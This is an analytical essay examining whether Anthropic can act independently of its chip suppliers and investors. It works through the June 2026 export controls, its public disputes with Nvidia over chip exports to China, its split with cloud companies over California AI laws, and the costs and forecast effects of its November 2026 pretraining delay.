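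Anthropic's dispute was with the Pentagon, a customer of its suppliers, and not with the suppliers' own AI businesses. The suppliers' support in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how they would react if Anthropic publicly opposed something they cared about.

### The export controls of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls are rules about which technology American companies may provide to foreigners. Anthropic could not offer the models again until July 1.

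This action applied directly to the models rather than going through the suppliers, so moving the models from Amazon's chips to Google's would have changed nothing. Anthropic would have been in the same position with any number of suppliers, or if it had owned all its data centers. Renting servers in Norway would not have helped either, because an American company remains subject to American export law wherever its computers are.

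Having many contracts may have made the interruption slightly more expensive. The minimum payments Anthropic has promised Google and Amazon, if spread evenly over time, come to about $1.4 billion for 19 days. Anthropic could not reduce these minimums on the grounds that the government had stopped it from selling its best products. But only part of the money was at risk, because it could still use the chips for research or to run older models.

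The damage was small because the action lasted only 19 days. All of them fell in the second quarter, which was still profitable for Anthropic, and its revenue grew by almost half in the next quarter. A six-month withdrawal would have been far more serious because Anthropic depends so heavily on its newest models.

Hegseth's ban would have been worse for Anthropic than the export controls if the government had been able to enforce it, because Anthropic can't train or run any model without computing power. But he needed dozens of companies with their own money and lawyers to obey an order that his own lawyers would not defend, while the Commerce Department needed only Anthropic to obey. A government that wants to stop a particular model will therefore probably go directly to its developer, and the number of suppliers will make no difference.

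## Nvidia and chip exports: disagreeing in public with an investor

Anthropic opposed Nvidia's efforts to sell advanced chips to China before Nvidia became an investor, and has continued to since. Two weeks after Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion, Anthropic urged the US Senate to keep a class of chips out of China, including one that Nvidia hoped to sell there. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded with scorn, but Nvidia bought more Anthropic shares in November 2026. On this issue, Anthropic has been free to act against a supplier's interests. However, restricting these sales also holds back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so this case is weaker evidence of how free Anthropic would be to take positions that cost it money.

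### What the two sides want

The US government has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since 2022. Dario Amodei defended the restrictions in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released models that came close to American ones at a lower cost, which raised doubts about whether the controls worked. Amodei argued that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the savings on training smarter models. He therefore expected that AI smarter than almost all humans would still take millions of chips. American companies would have them, and export controls would determine whether Chinese companies did too. He did not think smuggling could supply that many chips, because it is much harder to hide $100 billion of trade than $1 billion.

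Huang thinks the controls will backfire. About half the world's AI researchers are in China, and he told an audience in October 2025 that it was a mistake not to have them build on American technology, according to Fortune (2025). ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) also reports his argument that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei a protected market to catch up in. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) disputes this. It cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

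Nvidia has a lot of money at stake in China. Huang said in October 2025 that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero, and he has valued that market at $50 billion. After the US government began licensing some sales again in 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in one quarter, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report.

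### Before the investment

Amodei's essay called for a ban on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that was still legal to sell in China. The Trump administration restricted it that April, though Amodei was one of many people asking for this.

The two companies also clashed over the Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days. The rule put few limits on chip exports to close allies, capped them for most other countries and kept strict controls on adversaries such as China. Nvidia attacked it in what Fortune called an unusually blunt blog post. In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), published on April 30, Anthropic asked the government to keep the rule and tighten parts of it. The rule let buyers in the capped countries import up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a license. Anthropic wanted a lower limit because smugglers could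 place several orders just below it. It also proposed letting capped countries have more chips if their data centers were secure.

Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in prosthetic baby bumps and packed others alongside live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American firms should innovate "rather than tell tall tales", Fortune reported. Nvidia also accused Anthropic of using policy to suppress competition, according to TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* The government abandoned the rule in May, but in July Anthropic still called strict export controls a crucial next step, while welcoming much of the White House's AI Action Plan.

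Nvidia went into business with Anthropic anyway. Under the agreement that Anthropic (2025) announced on November 18, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud, running on Nvidia chips. Anthropic would use up to one gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems, and engineers at Anthropic and Nvidia would adapt Claude to Nvidia's chips and future Nvidia chips to Claude. Huang had complained a month earlier about losing the whole Chinese market, so Nvidia chose to invest in Anthropic while the policy Anthropic supported was costing Nvidia a great deal.

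### After the investment

On December 2 Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, testified to a Senate subcommittee. The government had already ruled out exports of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. In *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Chhabra asked the government to also block chips "manufactured by any company" that came close to Blackwell, such as those in the class of Nvidia's H200. He said relaxing the controls would come to look like "strategic folly". At about the same time, Huang was in Washington discussing AI policy with President Trump and Republican senators.

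Huang got what he wanted in January 2026, when the government began considering H200 exports case by case. Amodei was at the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him comparing the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The comparison was much harsher than anything in his essay a year earlier.

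Huang called the comparison "lunacy" in a podcast interview in April, according to Particle.news' *Jensen Huang Defends China Chip Sales*. In the same interview he said Nvidia had missed its chance to invest early in Anthropic and OpenAI and vowed not to repeat the mistake.

Anthropic took a gentler tone in its May policy paper. It asked the government to stop smuggling, close the loophole that lets Chinese companies use American chips in foreign data centers, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. It did not ask for the H200 licenses to end, which would have cost Nvidia more directly, and it named Nvidia first among the companies whose "incredible innovation" had given America its lead. But Anthropic had not changed its mind about licensed sales, since it listed looser chip controls among the causes of the worse of its two scenarios for 2028.

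The gentler tone has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic badly needed Nvidia's chips during the spring shortage, so it may not have wanted to annoy the company. It was also trying to repair its relationship with the Trump administration, which had approved the H200 sales. The second seems more likely because the paper praises the administration's AI policies several times, but both could be true.

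Amodei was blunt again by July. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) covers his reply to critics who blamed Anthropic for turning the administration against open models, which anyone can download and modify. He said that what he opposed was selling chips to China. He held to this even though the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic's own models the month before. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that in December Amodei opposed selling powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China. His position has hardly changed in nearly two years, although the chip in dispute is now the H200 instead of the H20.

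The disagreement has also spread beyond chip exports. In September 2026 Huang told a conference that AI needed no new laws, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*. Two weeks later he and other executives asked Amodei at the White House why he described AI's dangers in such extreme terms, and Amodei answered that companies should be honest with the public about what their models can do. This account comes from 凤凰网's *黄仁勋等科技领袖私下游说Anthropic CEO 质疑AI警告过于极端* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources.

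### Nvidia's money and chips

Nvidia does not appear to have reduced its investment in response. Press reports in April 2026 put its stake in Anthropic at about $10 billion, the full amount it had promised. In November, Nvidia bought more stock in the private sale that accompanied Anthropic's listing.

Anthropic's access to Nvidia's chips has grown too. Its minimum commitment to Microsoft grew by about half within a year, and it has since signed with SpaceX, Volta and the Nvidia-backed Lambda. But Nvidia could still have given Anthropic lower priority than it otherwise would have. If Nvidia sent Microsoft fewer chips than Microsoft wanted, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic's politics were part of the reason.

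Nvidia's tolerance is also less impressive because the government has mostly sided with Huang since the investment, so Anthropic's criticism has done Nvidia little harm. That could change. In November 2026, Nvidia stopped shipping the licensed chips to China without giving a reason, during the 11 days when Huang had resigned as chief executive. Huang was back by the end of the month and defended the sales to Congress on December 1, while officials from both parties called for stricter controls. If Congress banned the sales after hearing from Anthropic, Nvidia would have a much stronger reason to retaliate.

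Nvidia might not need to use its chips to put pressure on Anthropic. Huang has a close relationship with Trump, who pushed for his return to Nvidia. If Huang persuaded the president to act against Anthropic, TPUs and Trainium would not help the company much. Olson (2026), in *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic*, suggests that Anthropic's founders may have to soften their approach to Washington now that they have public shareholders, but she was writing five days after the listing, too early to know.

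### What Anthropic gains from export controls

Nvidia's accusation that Anthropic is trying to suppress competition has some basis. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that ranked above most of the models Anthropic and OpenAI offered. Fewer chips would make it harder for companies like Moonshot to keep up. Olson points out that both sides have commercial motives. Nvidia sells more chips if Anthropic has many thriving competitors, while Anthropic has to convince customers that Claude is worth a much higher price.

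Anthropic can reply that its China policy has also cost it sales. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever they were based, and Chhabra told the Senate that this put national security ahead of near-term profit. He suggested that Congress consider similar restrictions for the whole industry, which would keep Anthropic's American competitors from picking up the customers it had turned away.

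Whether Anthropic was sincere doesn't matter much for testing its independence, because Nvidia would lose the same sales and have the same reason to punish Anthropic either way. The motive matters more for predicting what Anthropic would do on other issues. A company that defies its investor when this helps its own business might not do so when defiance would harm that business.

Anthropic had also taken its position before Nvidia invested. If it had gone quiet in December 2025, journalists would have noticed and concluded that the investment was the reason. Avoiding a new argument would be much easier, and the export dispute can't show how often Anthropic does that.

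### Whether other chips made it cheaper to disagree

If the diversification argument is right, Anthropic can criticize Nvidia because it can also buy chips from Google and Amazon. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Huang, whom Big Technology quotes as saying that the growth of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium is "100% Anthropic". He was exaggerating, but he evidently sees Anthropic as the customer that keeps Nvidia's competitors growing. If Nvidia made its chips harder for Anthropic to get, Anthropic would spend even more with those competitors.

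Anthropic is also worth more to Nvidia than the licensed sales to China, which come to $9.6 billion a year at the latest quarterly rate. The one gigawatt in the November 2025 agreement would require an estimated $35 billion of chips, equal to about three and a half years of those sales to China, though Nvidia could sell the same chips to someone else in a shortage.

If Nvidia cut Anthropic off, the damage would be serious but limited, because most of Anthropic's orders are for other chips. Nvidia also can't take back chips that Microsoft or SpaceX has already installed.

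Having other chip suppliers better explains why Nvidia would hesitate to punish Anthropic than why Anthropic spoke up. Meta also uses AMD's chips and its own, yet its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, joined Huang in supporting the White House's light approach to regulation. Amodei probably would have wanted export controls even if Claude ran only on Nvidia's chips, though he might have been more careful about comparing Nvidia's sales to nuclear proliferation.

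### Laws that the cloud companies opposed

Anthropic has also disagreed with its cloud suppliers about AI safety laws. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, 2025, three weeks before it became law. Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Amazon and Google help fund, opposed it, as did the Consumer Technology Association, whose members include both companies.

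Trade groups do not always speak for each member, and Chamber of Progress says its corporate partners have no veto over its positions. Google's opposition was clearer in 2024, when it objected in its own name to SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed. Anthropic had asked for changes to that bill, then concluded that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

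Despite these disagreements, Google greatly expanded Anthropic's supply of TPUs in October 2025, weeks after SB 53 became law. But SB 53 threatened Google's business much less than export controls threaten Nvidia's, because the law mostly requires large developers to publish and follow safety policies like those Google already had.

The Diffusion Rule mattered more to Microsoft, a cloud company. In early 2025, Microsoft objected in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* that the rule capped exports of AI components to fast-growing markets and would help China sell its own technology there. Anthropic asked the government to keep the caps. That November, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

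## The November 2026 training delay: whether Anthropic can slow down

Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model for safety reasons. It could easily afford to wait six weeks, and its reserves would probably cover a year. Most of the pressure on Anthropic to keep going comes from competition with other developers. Its compute contracts add to that pressure, and they would matter much more in a slowdown of several years.

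### What stopped and what continued

Dario Amodei announced the delay on November 30 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In September he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In the new essay he proposes a law to slow the whole industry and lists what Anthropic is already doing alone.

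| Measure | What it holds back | What continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining of the next model moves from November to January at the earliest | The first and largest stage of training | Other research |
| No general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's misuse filters improve | Sales of new models | Sales of current models |
| A 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier | Using that model to improve later ones | The same research with older models |
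| More than 100 technical staff move to alignment, security and safeguards | Their work on making models more capable | The remaining staff's work on capabilities |

Amodei wanted the extra time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if the work is not far enough along by January.

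The delay might not be much of a sacrifice. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would now spend its time and computing power on their later training stages anyway. Another commenter replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic might also notice one, but none had reported on the delay by early December.

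The staff moves are harder to explain as part of a normal cycle. Constantin reports that they include several of the most senior leaders of capabilities work, and that dozens of other people had moved in the months before.

### What happens to capacity already paid for

Anthropic has to pay its suppliers during the delay, but it can use the chips to run smaller experiments, continue training models it has already pretrained, do safety research or serve more customers. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) notes that current models remain available, so customers keep using and paying for the part of the capacity that serves them.

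Anthropic could have afforded to leave every chip idle for six weeks. Its computing cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or about $4.5 billion for six weeks, which is less than 2 percent of its reserves of nearly $250 billion. The actual waste was probably a small fraction of that $4.5 billion.

The delay could cost Anthropic more in later sales. Its revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter. If that growth continued and depended entirely on new models, releasing each later model six weeks late would reduce revenue by about 16 percent, or about $11 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. The assumption is extreme, because revenue also grows when customers find new uses for existing models, and Anthropic might catch up. Still, a short delay costs Anthropic more by putting it behind its competitors than by leaving rented chips unused.

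Pausing releases affects sales sooner than delaying pretraining does. Constantin reports that some launches have already been delayed, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old. Anthropic got through the 19-day withdrawal in June without much harm, so it can evidently survive a pause of a few weeks, but the current pause has no end date.

### How six weeks becomes two or three days

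The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland adds that the group's model probably underestimates this effect slightly.

The estimate comes from a simulation of how AI speeds up its own development, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The simulation tracks "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms. It also requires a value for how much effective compute a company needs before AI can replace its programmers.

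The group prefers to set that level by measuring how much AI already speeds up programmers. If they work three times as fast with AI, the gain is two. The group estimates how long the gain takes to double and extends the trend to the point where a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. More capable AI then speeds up research, which produces still more capable AI.

In November, the group began forecasting faster progress. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably become able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

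In the simulation, the 42-day pretraining delay sets Anthropic back only two or three days, probably mainly because the company keeps doing research. Its researchers can spend the six weeks improving algorithms and training methods, so the model they start in January should be better than the one they would have started in November.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are medians of wide ranges, and they assume that Anthropic keeps the rule as AI progress accelerates. Gould and Bostock ran the same group's model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the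 effect is small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Amodei had written in his September essay of gaining "an extra year or two". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the difference. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, and he now says Amodei is offering to slow to 85.

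These estimates also make the delay weaker evidence of Anthropic's independence. The delay cost little and achieved little because most of Anthropic's research continued and its chips stayed busy. To gain a year, Anthropic would have to stop much more of its research, which it has not yet tried.

### How investors and suppliers responded

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on the day the delay was announced, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh. They had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how shareholders viewed the delay, particularly when the price had been swinging so widely. Investors may have thought that the delay was too short to matter, or that it made costly regulation or an accident less likely.

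No supplier is known to have objected. Google and Amazon had little reason to, because Anthropic owes them the same minimum payments whether it trains a model in November or January. Firm contracts therefore make suppliers more patient about a short delay. But as shareholders, Google and Amazon could lose much more from a long delay.

In September, several suppliers had supported the general idea of a slowdown. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft agreed with Amodei's call to slow down, as did OpenAI's Sam Altman. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had argued against slowing down two days before the essay appeared. The supporters all have their own AI models, and the slowdown they endorsed would also restrain their competitors. Huang sells chips to all of them, so he stands to lose from any slowdown,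 whether it applies to one company or all of them.

These reactions don't show how a supplier would treat Anthropic if Anthropic alone stopped training for a year. Google might be happy for Gemini to move ahead, although its stake in Anthropic would lose value. Amazon has less to gain from a pause because its own models are weaker competitors to Claude.

### The promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards, even if other developers did not pause. It made this commitment in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. The policy sets out which safeguards Anthropic needs as its models become more capable.

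Anthropic withdrew that unilateral promise in February 2026, in version 3 of the policy. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it believed it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It also said that governments had been slow to act and that one company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone.

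The reasons Anthropic gave for changing the policy were about competitors and governments, and the timing also suggests that the big compute contracts were not the main reason. Anthropic changed the policy before it signed most of them, including its current agreements with Google, Amazon and SpaceX. It had already ordered a great deal of capacity from Google and Microsoft and was presumably planning to buy more, so the contracts may have played some part.

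The prospectus took a similar position in October. Mowshowitz read it as saying that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only if others did. He also thought it understated how much Anthropic would give up for safety, perhaps to make the company look normal. Five weeks later Anthropic delayed pretraining without waiting for anyone else, which supports his view that it would give up more than the prospectus suggested.

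In the November 2 amendment to its prospectus, quoted by Rijo, Anthropic also warned that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. According to Constantin, Anthropic said later that month that it had met the definition. But Amodei presented the delay as a recent decision to require a higher standard, and did not say that the policy had forced the delay. Anthropic is therefore free to end the delay.

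The delay is also small compared with the acceleration that METR estimated. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts that acceleration with Amodei's calls to slow down. At twice the old speed, even if Anthropic stopped all research for six weeks of a year, it could make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it used to make in 92.

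### Competition or contracts

Competition alone gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep pace. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of AI companies signed in July, says each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It does not mention compute contracts.

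There is also a moral argument for staying in the race, which doesn't depend on the contracts. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks readers to suppose that the development of very powerful AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic does it and a 60 percent chance if a competitor does. If Anthropic drops out and the competitor takes its place, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 percentage points.

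This argument assumes that Anthropic's participation does not speed up everyone else. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but thinks that Anthropic's example improves other companies' safety practices enough to justify it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that those practices are still too inadequate to justify the acceleration. If Anthropic's presence lowered the competitor's chance of success from 75 percent to 60, and Anthropic was as likely as the competitor to finish first, the overall chance would be 70 percent, lower than if Anthropic had stayed out. Nobody knows the real numbers, but neither side of this argument depends on what Anthropic owes Amazon.

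The difference between what Amodei recommends and what Anthropic does may be the best evidence about the cause. He wants the law to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on every company, but Anthropic adopted only 14 days for itself. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, sees this as a sign of investor pressure to keep up in the race. Anthropic's payments to suppliers would be the same whether or not OpenAI also had to wait, so the payments cannot by themselves explain why a longer wait is acceptable only if everyone shares it. Competition can. (Proposing a law is also cheaper than following it, so Amodei's recommendation may overstate what Anthropic would accept.)

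The contracts do make falling behind more costly. If Anthropic rented all its chips by the month, it could stop research and save most of its research computing bill, at least $26 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. Under fixed contracts it has to keep paying, so it would lose sales without saving much. A company with large fixed bills therefore has more reason to fear competition.

On the other hand, long contracts let a developer pause training without losing its computing capacity, which matters most in a shortage. A company renting by the month might find after a six-month pause that OpenAI had taken its chips. Anthropic could use its reserved capacity for safety research during a pause, then resume training with it.

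The contracts might also influence which kind of slowdown Anthropic favors. Lifland prefers a limit on how much computing companies use for AI research, while Amodei puts more weight on blocking dangerous models until their safeguards improve. A strict limit on research computing could leave Anthropic paying for chips it was not allowed to use, unless it found enough customers for them. No evidence shows that this is why Amodei prefers the other approach, and he may think it would work better.

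### What a longer pause would cost

Anthropic could probably afford a year without new frontier models, though it would be expensive. The table compares three levels of revenue with the payments it has already agreed to make ($70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and about $117 billion in a typical later year) plus $23 billion a year of other costs.

| If revenue averages | Sales in the year | Shortfall to September 2027 | Shortfall in a typical later year |
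| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The third-quarter rate | $68 billion | $26 billion | $72 billion |
| Three quarters of it | $51 billion | $43 billion | $89 billion |
| Half of it | $34 billion | $60 billion | $106 billion |

Even in the worst of these cases, one year would use less than half of Anthropic's reserves. Two years at half the revenue would cost about $166 billion and leave around $84 billion, less than Anthropic would need for a third year. Google and Amazon might not provide the conditional funding they have promised during a long pause.

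If Anthropic stopped training, it could also cancel its SpaceX leases and save about $37 billion a year. That is more than its research computing bill at the third-quarter rate, so the right to cancel makes a long pause considerably easier. Anthropic's planned move to cheaper long-term contracts would make stopping more expensive.

A slowdown shared by all developers would reduce competitive pressure but leave the contracts in place. Customers would have no newer model to switch to, so Anthropic's revenue would probably hold up much better than if it stopped alone. Some competitors now say they want this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) report in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They think the idea would help,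 but less than other ways of slowing down.

In September, Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two. Anthropic could afford that, since its reserves would last until about the end of 2030 even if revenue stayed flat. But Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. A slowdown that long would probably force Anthropic to renegotiate with its suppliers. They might agree to lower payments, since OpenAI and other customers would be in similar trouble, but they could ask for control over Anthropic in exchange.

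Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop developing models if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. The contracts do not legally prevent this, and the founders and the Trust could approve it over the objections of outside shareholders. But Anthropic could not pay most of the $900 billion it owes if it stopped permanently. It might go bankrupt, and its suppliers, as some of its largest creditors, would then have a say in what happened to its existing models.
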